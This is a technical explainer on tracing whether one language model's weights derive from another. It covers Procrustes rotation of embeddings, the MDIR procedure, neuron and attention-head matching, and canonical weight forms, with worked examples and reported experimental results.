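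The token embeddings are the natural place to look for the rotation, because reordering neurons or heads does not affect them and each row belongs to a known token. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists equal widths and known pairs of vectors among the requirements for this kind of alignment, and two models with the same tokenizer provide tens of thousands of such pairs. Fine-tuning also changes the embeddings very little. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine similarities among 20,000 tokens in each of several models, and found that these similarities had a correlation close to 1 between Llama 3 base models and their instruction-tuned versions.

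### Derive the best rotation

Let E and E′ be the two embedding matrices, with one row per shared token in the same order. If the second model is a rotated copy that someone then trained a little, E′ is EQᵀ plus a small error. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal matrix Q that makes the squared distance between E′ and EQᵀ as small as possible. Writing ‖·‖² for the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and expanding the square, gives

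‖E′ − EQᵀ‖² = ‖E′‖² + ‖E‖² − 2 tr(XQᵀ), where X = E′ᵀE.

The first two terms do not depend on Q, because a rotation preserves lengths. The best Q therefore maximizes tr(XQᵀ). The matrix X is the cross-product of the two embedding matrices and is d × d regardless of the number of tokens.

Now take the singular value decomposition X = LΣRᵀ, where L and R are orthogonal and Σ holds the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … on its diagonal. Then

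tr(XQᵀ) = tr(ΣZ) = σ₁z₁₁ + σ₂z₂₂ + …, where Z = RᵀQᵀL.

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every diagonal entry equals 1, which makes Z the identity and gives

Q = LRᵀ.

The examiner computes the cross-product, drops its stretch factors and keeps the two rotations. The result, called the orthogonal factor of X, can include a reflection.

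### Three tokens in two dimensions

Suppose two models share the tokens "is", "take" and "-tion", and the second model is a copy of the first, rotated by 30 degrees and then slightly changed.

| Token | First model | After an exact 30-degree rotation | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | (2, 0) | (1.73, 1.00) | (1.7, 1.1) |
| take | (0, 1) | (−0.50, 0.87) | (−0.5, 0.9) |
| -tion | (1, 1) | (0.37, 1.37) | (0.4, 1.3) |

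To compute each entry of the cross-product X, we multiply one channel of the second model by one channel of the first at each token and add up the results. The top left entry is 1.7·2 − 0.5·0 + 0.4·1 = 3.8. The rows of X are (3.8, −0.1) and (3.5, 2.2).

It decomposes into a turn by −16.9 degrees, a stretch by 5.38 and 1.62 along the two axes, and a turn by 47.9 degrees. Leaving out the stretch gives a single turn of 47.9 − 16.9 = 31.0 degrees. The resulting estimate, with rows (0.857, −0.514) and (0.514, 0.857), is wrong by about one degree.

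We can check the answer with a lemma from *Implicit Regularization in Nonconvex Statistical Estimation* (2017), which implies that a candidate Q is optimal exactly when QᵀX is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Here QᵀX has rows (5.06, 1.05) and (1.05, 1.94). It is symmetric and both its eigenvalues are positive, so Q is optimal.

The squared distance left after rotating by the estimated 31 degrees is 0.0157, compared with 0.0177 for the true 30 degrees. The estimate leaves a smaller distance because it also fits some of the noise.

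### Why a good fit is not enough

*When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) proves that a rotation can align two sets of vectors whenever their inner products nearly agree. If the root-mean-square difference between the inner products is δ, the average squared distance between corresponding vectors after the best rotation is at most √(2d)·δ. An examiner who finds that two models' embeddings have matching inner products therefore knows that a good rotation exists.

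The guarantee is weak at large widths. For d = 4,096, the factor √(2d) is about 90, and unrelated vectors of length 1 have an average squared distance of 2, so the bound is informative only if δ is below about 0.022.

More importantly, the theorem also applies to independently trained models. Maystre and colleagues want to make such models interchangeable, for example when a company retrains its film recommender on newer ratings. Language models can also learn similar embeddings from similar text. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compares two independent training runs of OLMo 1B. One run used a single matrix for embeddings and output ("tied"), and the other used a separate matrix for each. The average cosine similarity between the tied matrix and the other run's output matrix was 0.014 before alignment and 0.669 after the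 best rotation. The same number of random vectors of the same width would reach only about 0.17 after alignment, so most of the similarity comes from what the models learned.

When a model has separate input and output embeddings, the two behave differently. In the untied OLMo run, the input matrix still had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with its initial values after 20,000 training steps, while the output matrix had fallen to 0.56. Lee and colleagues also found a difference in Llama 3 models with separate matrices. The output vectors had similar relative positions across model sizes, but the input vectors did not.

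If a model has separate input and output embeddings, it makes sense to start with the input embeddings, because they keep more of the initial weights and less of what any model would learn from the same text. A tied matrix is closer to an output matrix, so two tied models must match more closely to suggest a shared origin. As a guide to how closely, *Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (2023) reports that the embeddings of XLM-R models of different sizes scored 0.99 out of 1 on a measure of similarity up to rotation, compared with 0.15 to 0.27 for a random matrix.

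### The MDIR procedure

Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction (MDIR), the method of Zhang and Goldstein, avoids this problem by looking at the rotation itself instead of the quality of the fit. It works as follows:

1. Keep only the rows of E and E′ for tokens that both vocabularies contain.
2. Compute the cross-product and its orthogonal factor, Q̂.
3. Find the permutation P closest to Q̂. This is a linear assignment problem: choose one entry from each row and column of Q̂ so that their sum, called the trace, is as large as possible.
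4. If the trace is too large for chance, which MDIR expresses as a p-value, take P as the true rotation. Otherwise keep Q̂.
5. Undo the rotation in the layers and repeat the procedure on their matrices.

For an ordinary fine-tune, Q̂ should be close to the identity, because the gradient never points along a symmetry. This argument is not exact for Adam, the most common training algorithm, but Zhang and Goldstein report strong results even on models further trained on trillions of tokens. If someone reordered the channels, Q̂ is close to a permutation, and step 3 recovers the order. For models with independent initial weights, Q̂ should look like a random rotation, whose entries are all small, typically about 1/64 at a width of 4,096.

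The assignment in step 3 takes time at most proportional to the cube of the width. It is faster to take the largest entry in each row and check that no two are in the same column. Multiplying all the embeddings by a positive constant has no effect, since it changes only the stretch factors, which the method drops.

Flipping a channel's sign produces an entry near −1, so a search for the largest sum misses that match. An examiner can run the assignment on absolute values and read off the signs afterwards, but must then allow for the larger number of possibilities when judging the result.

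The gains should be folded before step 5. In the copy, a matrix W that reads from the stream, such as W_V, has become W′ = SWQᵀ, where S is any change inside the heads. Multiplying W′ by Q̂ on the right removes the rotation of the stream and leaves approximately SW. Finding S is then a second Procrustes problem, and its solution is the orthogonal factor of W′Q̂Wᵀ. If nobody changed the inside of the heads, S is the identity and the large entries of the solution lie on the diagonal. When the models have different numbers of layers, MDIR first compares every pair of layers to find which ones correspond.

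The same formula works less well for an MLP. In Llama 2 7B, W′Q̂Wᵀ would have 11,008 rows and columns for the gate or up matrix, but its rank is at most 4,096, so it only partly determines S. It also takes a lot of computation. Zhang and Goldstein suggest using only the up matrix if the noise is low enough.

### When the estimate is a general rotation

The two-dimensional estimate above was a turn of 31 degrees, which is not close to any permutation. Similarly, if someone rotates a real model's stream by a random orthogonal matrix, Q̂ comes out close to that matrix and looks just like the random rotation between two unrelated models. Step 3 then finds no good permutation, and the embedding test gives no evidence either way. Zhang and Goldstein say a shared origin is still possible in this case.

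The evidence then has to come from the layers. MDIR uses Q̂ to undo the rotation everywhere and looks for a diagonal or a permutation in the attention matrices. This is a fair test because estimating Q̂ did not involve the layers. A rotation fitted to the embeddings of two unrelated models should not line up their value matrices in layer 20, for example, and alignment in layer after layer would be hard to explain by chance.

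The fit of the embeddings can still help, because a rotated copy with little further training should fit almost perfectly, well above the 0.669 of the two OLMo runs. The examiner can estimate Q̂ from half of the shared tokens and measure the fit on the other half, so that fitting noise does not inflate the result.

Zhang and Goldstein describe the procedure for general rotations but report no experiment with a model rotated this way. As a control, they trained four models of 291 million parameters, using two random seeds and two datasets. Models with the same seed showed a clear diagonal in the embedding comparison. Models with different seeds gave no significant result, but their attention matrices showed some block patterns, which Zhang and Goldstein attribute to similar features learned from the same data. An examiner whose only evidence comes from the layers should therefore run the same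 comparison on models known to be unrelated.

### Adding noise to the embeddings

Zhang and Goldstein tested how robust the estimate is by adding random noise to the embeddings of Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 3B. At a noise level of 1, the noise is as large as the typical embedding entry. The table gives the trace divided by the model's width, so 1 is a perfect match. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

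| Noise level | Cosine similarity, both models | Qwen3 trace | Qwen3 MMLU | Llama 3.2 trace | Llama 3.2 MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50.4% | 1 | 54.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.99998 | 49.7% | 0.99992 | 53.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.958 | 0.9998 | 40.0% | 0.9993 | 51.3% |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.998 | 27.1% | 0.992 | 26.0% |
| 3 | 0.316 | 0.982 | 25.7% | 0.931 | 24.9% |

Both models failed at much lower noise levels than the alignment did. At a noise level of 1, they performed close to chance, while the trace was still above 0.99.

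The alignment holds up so well because each entry of the cross-product is a sum over the whole vocabulary, more than 100,000 tokens in both models. The noise is independent across tokens, so most of it cancels in the sum. Cosine similarity doesn't benefit from this cancellation and falls to 1/√(1 + s²) at noise level s, whatever the model.

Unlike random noise, training can move the embeddings of many tokens in the same direction at once, and such changes do not cancel in the sum. The noise test is therefore good evidence that random noise won't hide a copy, but weaker evidence that long retraining won't.

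### Replacing the tokenizer

A harder test discards the original embeddings. Zhang and Goldstein took Qwen2.5 0.5B, which has a width of 896, and replaced its tokenizer with the one from GPT-NeoX, an older open model. They set all the new embeddings to zero, kept every other weight, and trained the whole model on 12 billion tokens. At several points during training, they compared the new embeddings with the original ones for the tokens that the two vocabularies share.

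| Training tokens (billions) | Trace (maximum 896) | Channels matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 94.5 | 110 of 896 |
| 3.28 | 179.6 | 828 of 896 |
| 4.82 | 254.6 | 896 of 896 |
| 12.05 | 325.9 | 896 of 896 |

The new embeddings returned to the old coordinates even though none of the original embedding values remained. This is probably because the inherited layers still read the residual stream in those coordinates, so a new vector is useful to them only if it points in the right direction.

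At 1.64 billion tokens, MDIR's result was not significant, because its formula requires a trace above about 102 at this width. But a random permutation leaves only one channel in its original place on average, so if an examiner had decided in advance to test for unchanged order, 110 correct channels would already be strong evidence. MDIR's test is stricter because it allows for every possible order.

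The final trace is 36% of the maximum, far below the values in the noise test, and the experiment covers one small model whose other weights were not rotated or reordered. That model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, also ties its input and output embeddings. Lopardo and colleagues found that the output side dominates the early training of a tied matrix and that separate input embeddings change much more slowly, so a model with separate matrices might need more training before its new input embeddings line up.

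### When the estimate is unreliable

The number of shared tokens is the first thing to check, because the cross-product can have full rank only if there are at least as many shared tokens as channels. With 3,000 shared tokens and a width of 4,096, at least 1,096 dimensions remain free, and any rotation within them fits equally well. Too few tokens also make unrelated models look alike. A hundred random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so if their lengths are similar, some rotation maps them almost exactly onto any other such set.

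Even enough tokens may not determine the rotation if their vectors barely vary in some direction. Suppose the three tokens in the example were at (2, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0). The second singular value of the cross-product would be zero, and a 30-degree rotation would fit just as well as a reflection that sends the first axis to the same place. *What is the Polar Decomposition?* (2020) gives a similar three-dimensional example and notes that the solution is unique if the cross-product is nonsingular, meaning that none of its singular values is zero.

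Values close to zero cause trouble too. A theorem quoted in *Complete Dictionary Learning via ℓ⁴-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group* (2019) limits the error in the rotation to

2 / (s + s′) × (the change in the cross-product),

where s and s′ are the smallest singular values before and after the change. In the example with three tokens, this gives a limit of 0.087, and the actual error was 0.024. If the smallest singular values were a hundred times smaller, the limit would be useless. Small values are common because the cross-product of a matrix with its near copy roughly squares the singular values. A direction with a hundredth of the largest stretch in the embeddings has only a ten-thousandth in the cross-product.

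This is a worst case, but Li (1994) points out in *Relative Perturbation Bounds for the Unitary Polar Factor* that the data sometimes determine the orthogonal factor much more accurately than such limits imply. To a first approximation, the error in the plane of two directions depends on the sum of their singular values, so directions with large singular values can be accurate even when those with small ones are not.

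Another source of error is undertrained embeddings, which belong to tokens that almost never appear in the training text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found that these tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary, with 20 confirmed cases in Llama 2 7B and 2,450 in Qwen1.5 32B. In a model with separate input and output matrices, the input vector of such a token either keeps its initial value or shrinks toward zero. In an output or tied matrix, the vectors of these tokens drift in a common direction, so the examiner can learn little from them about any other direction.

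A few hundred such tokens hardly matter among 100,000. They matter more when the shared vocabulary is small, or when nearly every embedding is undertrained, as at the start of the tokenizer experiment. An untrained input vector can be useful because it may preserve a sample of the initial weights. If many of these vectors match between two models after the same rotation, similar training text cannot explain the match.

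The last problem is that the value-output basis inside an attention head can change by any invertible matrix B, but the Procrustes solution is always a rotation. If B stretches some directions, MDIR can only approximate it, and Zhang and Goldstein leave the general case to future work. The examiner can avoid the problem by comparing products, because B cancels in the altered model and W_O′W_V′ equals QW_OW_VQᵀ. Multiplying by Q̂ᵀ on the left and Q̂ on the right gives approximately W_OW_V, which the examiner can compare with the original entry by entry. If the examiner uses the product for a whole layer, the heads don't need to be matched first.

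## Match neurons and attention heads between two models

After an examiner has undone a rotation of the residual stream, the neurons and attention heads of a copied model may still be in a different order. To find the right order, the examiner scores every neuron of one model against every neuron of the other and looks for the pairing with the highest total score.

### Pair three neurons by hand

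Suppose a layer has two inputs and three neurons. The table gives each neuron's incoming weights in two models and the cosine similarity of every pair. All six weight vectors have length 5.

| First model | X (−3, 4) | Y (4, 3) | Z (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (5, 0) | −0.60 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 (3, 4) | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 3 (−4, 3) | 0.96 | −0.28 | 0.60 |

One shortcut is to repeatedly match the most similar remaining pair. This pairs 2 with Y and 3 with X, each with a similarity of 0.96, which leaves 1 with Z at 0, for a total of 1.92.

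Subtracting 0.2 from every entry in column Y makes the best pairing easy to find. Every complete pairing uses exactly one entry from that column, so all the totals fall by 0.2 and their ranking stays the same. The largest entries in the three rows are now 0.60 (1 with Y), 0.80 (2 with Z) and 0.96 (3 with X). They are in different columns, so they form a valid pairing, and no other pairing can beat it because every row contributes its largest entry. With the original numbers, this pairing's total is 0.80 + 0.80 + 0.96 = 2.56.

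This is a linear assignment problem. The Hungarian algorithm finds the right amounts to subtract for a table of any size, and the number of steps it takes grows with the cube of the number of neurons. For the 11,008 neurons in a Llama 2 7B layer, that is about 1.3 trillion steps, which is feasible on a computer. Computing the similarities beforehand takes about another 500 billion multiplications.

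### Why gate, up and down must agree

Reordering the neurons of a gated MLP requires moving the rows of G and U and the columns of D together. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that, in general, no change that preserves the output can reorder the rows of G differently from the rows of U.

An examiner can therefore match G, U and D separately and compare the three pairings. Two random orderings of 11,008 neurons agree at one position on average, so chance can't plausibly explain pairings from G and U that agree for thousands of neurons. Pairings between unrelated models may still agree somewhat more often than random orderings, because a feature that both models have learned can produce the same match in G and in U. Zhu and colleagues base a significance test on agreement between pairings.

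Someone may have flipped the signs of a row of U and the matching column of D, which makes the cosine similarity of a true pair negative in both matrices. The examiner should therefore use the absolute value of the cosine similarity when matching U and D, but not when matching G, whose rows keep their sign.

Adding the scores from all three matrices gives a more reliable pairing because some of the noise averages out, but it leaves no independent matrix to check the pairing against. It makes sense to match on G alone first, check the pairing on U and D, and combine all three only for the final comparison.

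### Comparing weights or activations

Weight matching needs only the two models' files, but it fails unless both models use the same coordinates for the residual stream. In the three-neuron example, suppose we rotate the second model's residual stream by 90 degrees. The weights of X, Y and Z become (−4, −3), (−3, 4) and (−5, 0). The best pairing now matches 1 with X, 2 with Y and 3 with Z. Its total is just 0.28, and all three pairs are wrong.

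Activation matching avoids this problem. The examiner runs both models on the same text, records each neuron's activation at every token, and pairs the neurons whose lists of activations are most alike. Rotating the stream doesn't change these numbers, because the weights and the input rotate together. For the input (1, 2), neuron Y originally gives 4·1 + 3·2 = 10. After the quarter turn, the input is (−2, 1) and Y's weights are (−3, 4), which gives 6 + 4 = 10 again. Gain folding doesn't change the activations either, so the examiner can skip it too.

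Zhu and colleagues record the outputs of G and U separately on Wikipedia text, so they can compare the pairing from G with the pairing from U. The comparison doesn't cover D, because D acts only after the hidden activations. The two models need tokenizers that split the text in the same way, or their activations won't line up token by token.

The bigger drawback is that unrelated models can have similar activations. Ainsworth and colleagues justify activation matching on the grounds that two models must learn similar features to do the same task. This similarity helps when merging models, but for an examiner it raises the background similarity that a true copy has to exceed. Weight matching is the better first choice if the examiner can recover the rotation, and activation matching is a useful check or fallback.

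### Optimal Transport Fusion and Git Re-Basin

Most methods for matching neurons come from research on merging separately trained networks. Averaging their weights directly fails because neuron 5 in one network is usually unrelated to neuron 5 in the other. Singh and Jaggi (2019), in *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport*, averaged two image classifiers that were each about 90% accurate on a dataset with ten classes, and the result was 17% accurate. Aligning the neurons before averaging raised this to 86%.

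Singh and Jaggi's method, Optimal Transport Fusion, goes through the layers once, from first to last. At each layer, it reorders the incoming weights to match the order found for the previous layer, pairs neurons by those weights or by the neurons' activations, and averages the paired neurons. When matching by activations, they typically used 100 to 400 images, though 25 were enough to beat direct averaging.

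The pairing can be "soft", meaning that a neuron can be split among several partners. For example, if one layer has three neurons and the other has two, each of the two is paired with the equivalent of one and a half neurons. This allows networks of different widths to be merged.

A single pass has a weakness, which Singh and Jaggi acknowledge. Reordering one layer also reorders the columns of the next layer's weights, so the best order for each layer depends on its neighbors on both sides. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best orders for all layers together is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. In *Git Re-Basin* they use an approximate method called coordinate descent:

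1. Start with every layer in its stored order.
2. Visit the layers in random order. At each one, hold the other layers fixed, score every pair of neurons by their incoming and outgoing weights together, and solve the linear assignment problem.
3. Repeat until nothing changes.

Each change raises the total similarity and the number of orderings is finite, so the procedure must stop, though its answer may not be the best one. It took 3 seconds on a small network and 33 seconds on ResNet50, a standard image classifier. In a handful of tests, Ainsworth and colleagues shuffled networks at random, and the procedure recovered the exact permutation after three or four passes. Those tests are closer to an examiner's problem than the merging experiments are.

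The paper also presents activation matching and a method that learns the permutation by reducing the error of a half-and-half blend of the two networks. This second method gave the best blends, but the improvement over weight matching was fairly small, and it needs training data and far more compute.

Researchers judge a blend by measuring the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) along the straight line between the two models' weights. The loss barrier is the highest loss on this line minus the average loss of the two endpoints. If the endpoints have losses of 2.0 and 2.2 and the loss peaks at 3.0 between them, the barrier is 0.9. Two models with a barrier of about zero have linear mode connectivity.

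Ainsworth and colleagues were the first to find a zero barrier between independently trained ResNets, on the small image dataset CIFAR-10, but only for networks much wider than the standard version. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, Git Re-Basin's weight matching reduced the barrier by 67%. The blended network was 51% accurate, compared with 1.4% for Optimal Transport Fusion. Limiting Git Re-Basin to one pass lowered its accuracy to about 7%, so most of the advantage came from repeated passes.

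The method fails on narrow networks, on networks early in training, and with some learning rates. For some pairs of networks, no permutation can work. Ainsworth and colleagues built two tiny networks that both check whether a point is in the upper left quarter of a square. One tests the vertical position in its first layer and the horizontal position in its second, and the other does the reverse. They classify every point the same way, but reordering neurons within a layer can't move a test from one layer to another.

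### Whole transformers

Matching a transformer's MLP neurons is easier in one respect. Each MLP reads from and writes to the residual stream, so once the examiner knows the stream's rotation, the best neuron order in one MLP doesn't depend on the order in any other. Solving one linear assignment problem per layer then gives the exact best pairing, without repeated passes.

Theus and colleagues align independently trained transformers in this way. They estimate a single rotation from the weights that read from or write to the residual stream, and use it when matching the neurons and heads. Their learned version starts from this alignment and adjusts the rotation and permutations to lower the loss of blends of the two models, mixed in proportions between 40:60 and 60:40.

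They tested the methods on two small GPT-2-style models with six layers, trained from scratch on books:

| Alignment | Loss barrier |
|---|---|
| None | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 1.57 |
| Learned, permutations only in the stream | 1.58 |
| Learned, with a rotation | 0.41 |

The activation method, taken from other researchers' earlier work, differs from the weight method in more than the data it uses, so the table does not isolate the effect of matching on activations rather than weights. On small image transformers, learned matching with a rotation eliminated the barrier.

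Theus and colleagues found that the learned pairings of neurons and heads were essentially the same as those from weight matching, and that nearly all the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation. This suggests that an examiner who gets a poor match from weights should recheck the estimated rotation before trying a more elaborate way of pairing neurons.

The original rotation between the two models looked arbitrary, with angles spread almost evenly around the circle, as Zhang and Goldstein expect for models with independent initial weights. These models had no shared origin and still blended well after alignment, so a low loss barrier is not evidence that one model derives from another.

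### Pair the heads, then align their insides

An attention head is harder to match than a neuron because someone can change the basis inside it, so comparing query matrices directly could miss a copied head. Tran and colleagues, who proved the theorem on heads with rotary encoding, first pair the heads and then deal with their internal bases.

For each head they compute the query-key product A = W_QᵀW_K and the value-output product C = W_OW_V, which don't depend on the internal basis. The cost of pairing head i in one model with head j in the other is

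‖Aᵢ − A′ⱼ‖² + ‖Cᵢ − C′ⱼ‖²,

and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the lowest total cost. With 32 heads it needs only about 33,000 steps. The examiner has to undo any rotation of the residual stream first.

Tran and colleagues also subtract the mean from each row of A before comparing. In a LayerNorm model, this removes a part of A that has no effect, because the normalized inputs have mean zero before the gains and biases are applied. RMSNorm doesn't remove the mean, so subtracting it from the rows of A would discard information in a Llama-style model, and an examiner can skip this step.

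Matching heads in models with grouped-query attention takes two levels of assignment. In Llama 2 70B, where each group has eight query heads, the examiner would first find the best pairing of heads for every possible pair of groups, one from each model. The examiner would then match the groups by solving a second assignment problem, using the total score of each head pairing as the score for that pair of groups.

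The next step is to find the basis change inside each pair of heads. For the queries and keys, Tran and colleagues look for the matrix M that minimizes

‖W_Q − MW′_Q‖² + ‖W_K − M⁻ᵀW′_K‖².

Without rotary encoding, M can be any invertible matrix. The method starts with the best rotation and improves it by gradient descent, which also allows stretching. With rotary encoding, M is one complex number per pair of channels, so a head of width 128 gives 64 separate problems. In each, a formula gives the best angle for any given stretch, and a one-dimensional search finds the best stretch. The value-output basis can be any invertible matrix with or without rotary encoding, and the method also finds it by gradient descent.

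Tran and colleagues tested the two steps on image and text classifiers with six layers and four heads per layer. They replaced only the first attention layer with new random weights, retrained it several times with everything else fixed, and measured the barriers between the resulting models. The order their method chose for the four heads ranked between second and fifth on average among the 24 possible orders.

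The inner step made a much larger difference. The full method left roughly 7 to 11% of the loss barrier that the models had without alignment. When the inner step allowed only rotations, 10 to 16% remained, and when Tran and colleagues paired the heads but skipped the inner step, 62 to 91% remained. The two models in each pair shared all their other layers, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well two fully independent models can be aligned.

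Averaging weights requires the inner step, because the average of two query matrices is meaningless if they use different bases. An examiner who only wants to know whether two heads are related can skip this step and compare their products.

### Merging needs more than detection

Merging two models requires all their parts to work together after averaging. Tran and colleagues also retrained whole transformers from new random weights, and found linear mode connectivity only on small datasets. They tried many head orders and random seeds but did not find it on ImageNet or on three large text collections (WikiText-103, Enwik8 and One Billion Word). A better alignment might still lower the loss barriers between models, because their method doesn't rotate the residual stream, and this rotation accounted for most of the gain from learning in experiments by Theus and colleagues. Tran and colleagues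 point out that researchers generally can't certify that an alignment is the best possible, which makes it hard to prove that no low-loss path exists.

Detecting a derived model requires only that its neurons still resemble their counterparts in the parent. Because fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights, this resemblance can survive even if interpolating between the two models' weights would give a model that performs badly. Ainsworth and colleagues cite earlier work in which models fine-tuned from the same base did not always have linear mode connectivity, meaning that loss could rise along the straight line between their weights. A high loss barrier therefore doesn't rule out a shared origin.

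As with any alignment, the examiner has to compare the result with scores from unrelated models. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector's best match among 11,008 other random vectors has a cosine similarity of about 0.06, but neurons from unrelated trained models may match more closely.

The order of the neurons is also evidence. If nobody has shuffled a descendant's neurons, the best pairing will match most of them with neurons at the same positions in the parent. Independent training runs put the same feature in different places because, in an ordinary network, only the random initial weights determine which neuron learns which feature.

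The networks with fixed weights that Bürgin and colleagues studied can be an exception, because their design sets those weights to the same values in every run. When the fixed weights were large random numbers, independently trained image classifiers had similar features at the same positions, and leaving the neurons in their stored order scored almost as well as the best activation matching. When the fixed weights were all zero, the neurons were formally no longer interchangeable, but features still ended up at different positions, so matching was necessary.

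The effect also depends on the data. With large fixed weights and artificial data that varied in 32 independent directions, blending two runs without matching reduced accuracy by 6.1 percentage points. When the data varied in only two directions, accuracy fell by 46.4 points, because many neurons could then swap roles with little effect on performance.

An examiner should therefore check that the design has no fixed weights of this kind before treating a shared order as evidence. The standard Llama design has none, so if two models with that design have thousands of matching neurons at the same positions, they very probably started from the same weights.

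## Put one model's weights into a standard form

The alignment methods above compare two models at a time. Checking all 2.9 million Hugging Face repositories against each other would take about 4.2 trillion alignments. A registry that stores each model in canonical form computes that form only once per model.

### A procedure for transformers

The procedure below removes one symmetry at a time from a model with RMSNorm and a gated MLP. A LayerNorm model has to be converted to RMSNorm first.

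1. Fold the gains into the next matrices. This uses up the freedom to move scale between gains and weights.
2. Rotate the residual stream to the principal axes of the embeddings. For an embedding matrix E with one row per token, these are the eigenvectors of EᵀE, in order of decreasing eigenvalue. They turn with the stream, so every rotated copy ends up in the same position. Only the sign of each channel is still free.
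3. Balance the value and output matrices of each head. Take the singular value decomposition W_OW_V = LΣRᵀ, then store LΣ^½ as the output matrix and Σ^½Rᵀ as the value matrix. This uses up the choice of value-output basis, again except for signs. Without rotary encoding, the same method works for queries and keys.
4. Fix the signs. In each stream channel, make the embedding entry with the largest absolute value positive. Then apply the same rule to each row of the value matrices, flipping the matching output column too.
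5. Scale each row of U to length 1 and multiply the matching column of D by the old length. If the row's largest entry is negative, flip the signs of both.
6. Sort the neurons by the length of their rows in G, and the heads by the largest singular value of their value-output products. This uses up the permutations.

Step 3 can't be used for queries and keys with RoPE, because the new basis would mix channels from different rotary pairs. We can still choose only one complex number per pair. We can set its size so that the pair's query and key weights have equal length. For example, lengths of 8 and 2 would both become 4. In step 4, we can set its angle by treating the pair's two query rows as one row of complex numbers and rotating the pair until a chosen entry is real and positive.

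Even without RoPE, the queries and keys in two equivalent weight files can differ by a stretch as well as a rotation, so removing rotations is not enough to put them into a standard form. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, list only rotations shared by the queries and keys.

In grouped-query attention, step 3 must stack the output matrices of all the query heads that share a value head, then decompose the product of that stack and W_V. Step 6 sorts the query heads within each group and then sorts the groups.

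The decomposition in step 3 takes less computation than the matrix's size suggests. In Llama 2 7B, a head's value-output product is 4,096 by 4,096, but its rank is at most 128. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) solves the same problem for LoRA adapters, small files that store the change from fine-tuning as a product of two thin matrices. It splits each thin matrix into an orthogonal and a triangular factor, then decomposes the product of the two triangular factors. For a Llama 2 7B head, that product is only 128 by 128, and its decomposition, combined with the orthogonal factors, gives the exact singular value decomposition of the full matrix.

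Han and colleagues used these canonical forms to search for adapters trained on the same task. Their method scored 65.7 out of 100 on a measure of ranking quality, compared with 35.7 for the cosine similarity of the raw weights. Some of the improvement may come from the neural network they trained to process the canonical forms. On one of the four tasks, school mathematics problems, cosine similarity scored higher, with 33.4 against 25.0 for their method.

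Several steps could be done differently. For example, *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) suggests removing the freedom by turning some of the weights into the identity matrix. Doing this to the first 128 columns of W_V would leave no signs to fix, but it requires inverting a 128-by-128 block, which magnifies small differences if the block is nearly singular.

*On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) sorts neurons by their biases, but Llama's neurons have none. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) sorts them by their first weights, which works without biases but depends on the stream's basis. The length of a row in G does not depend on the basis, so an error in step 2 cannot affect it.

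### Neurons that swap places

Suppose two neurons have sort keys of 1.000 and 1.001. If fine-tuning raises the first key by 0.002, the neurons swap places in the canonical form. If the keys of 11,008 neurons are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, neighboring keys are about 0.00002 apart, and the same change moves a neuron past about 110 others.

De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023), in *Find the Lady*, found this problem in VGG-16, an image classifier. They ranked the neurons in one layer by the sum of their absolute weights, and the smallest gap between two sums was about 0.00001. Storing the weights at lower precision changed the ranking before it reduced the model's accuracy.

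Larger gaps do not necessarily help. De Sousa Trias and colleagues also created an artificial input that made the neurons' outputs differ by more than 1, and sorted the neurons by output. After 1% more training, only 10% of the neurons were still in the right place.

### Directions that turn freely

Principal axes and singular vectors are unstable when two singular values are nearly equal. The matrix with rows (1.001, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 1.001 and 1, and its main direction is the first axis. Changing both zeros to 0.001 turns the main direction by 31.7 degrees. The same change to the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), whose singular values are 3 and 1, turns it by only 0.03 degrees. If two singular values are exactly equal, any two perpendicular directions in their plane are equally valid.

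The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far a direction can turn. For a symmetric matrix, one version is

sin θ ≤ 2‖Δ‖ / gap,

where θ is the angle, ‖Δ‖ is the largest singular value of the change, and the gap is the distance from the direction's eigenvalue to the nearest other eigenvalue. In the first example ‖Δ‖ and the gap are both 0.001, so the limit is 2, which rules out nothing. In the second example the gap is 2 and the limit is 0.001. Wedin's theorem gives a similar limit for singular vectors.

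This instability is most harmful in step 2. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 principal axes, so some of the gaps between them are likely to be small. If two axes turn, two channels change in every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream.

### Duplicate, dead and nearly redundant neurons

Sorting also fails when a network contains duplicate or dead neurons, because some of their weights can change without changing the network's output. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* solves this for tanh networks with one hidden layer by removing redundant neurons first. Its algorithm merges neurons that compute the same function up to sign, moves constant outputs into the output bias, and sets the weights of every unneeded neuron to zero. It then makes the remaining incoming weights positive and sorts the neurons.

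For example, take the network

3·tanh(2x + 1) − tanh(−2x − 1) + 0·tanh(5x + 4).

The second term equals +tanh(2x + 1), so the algorithm merges the first two neurons into 4·tanh(2x + 1). The third neuron has no effect on the output, so its weights are set to zero. The algorithm gives the same result for every other three-neuron network that computes the same function, so it is an exact test of equivalence for these networks.

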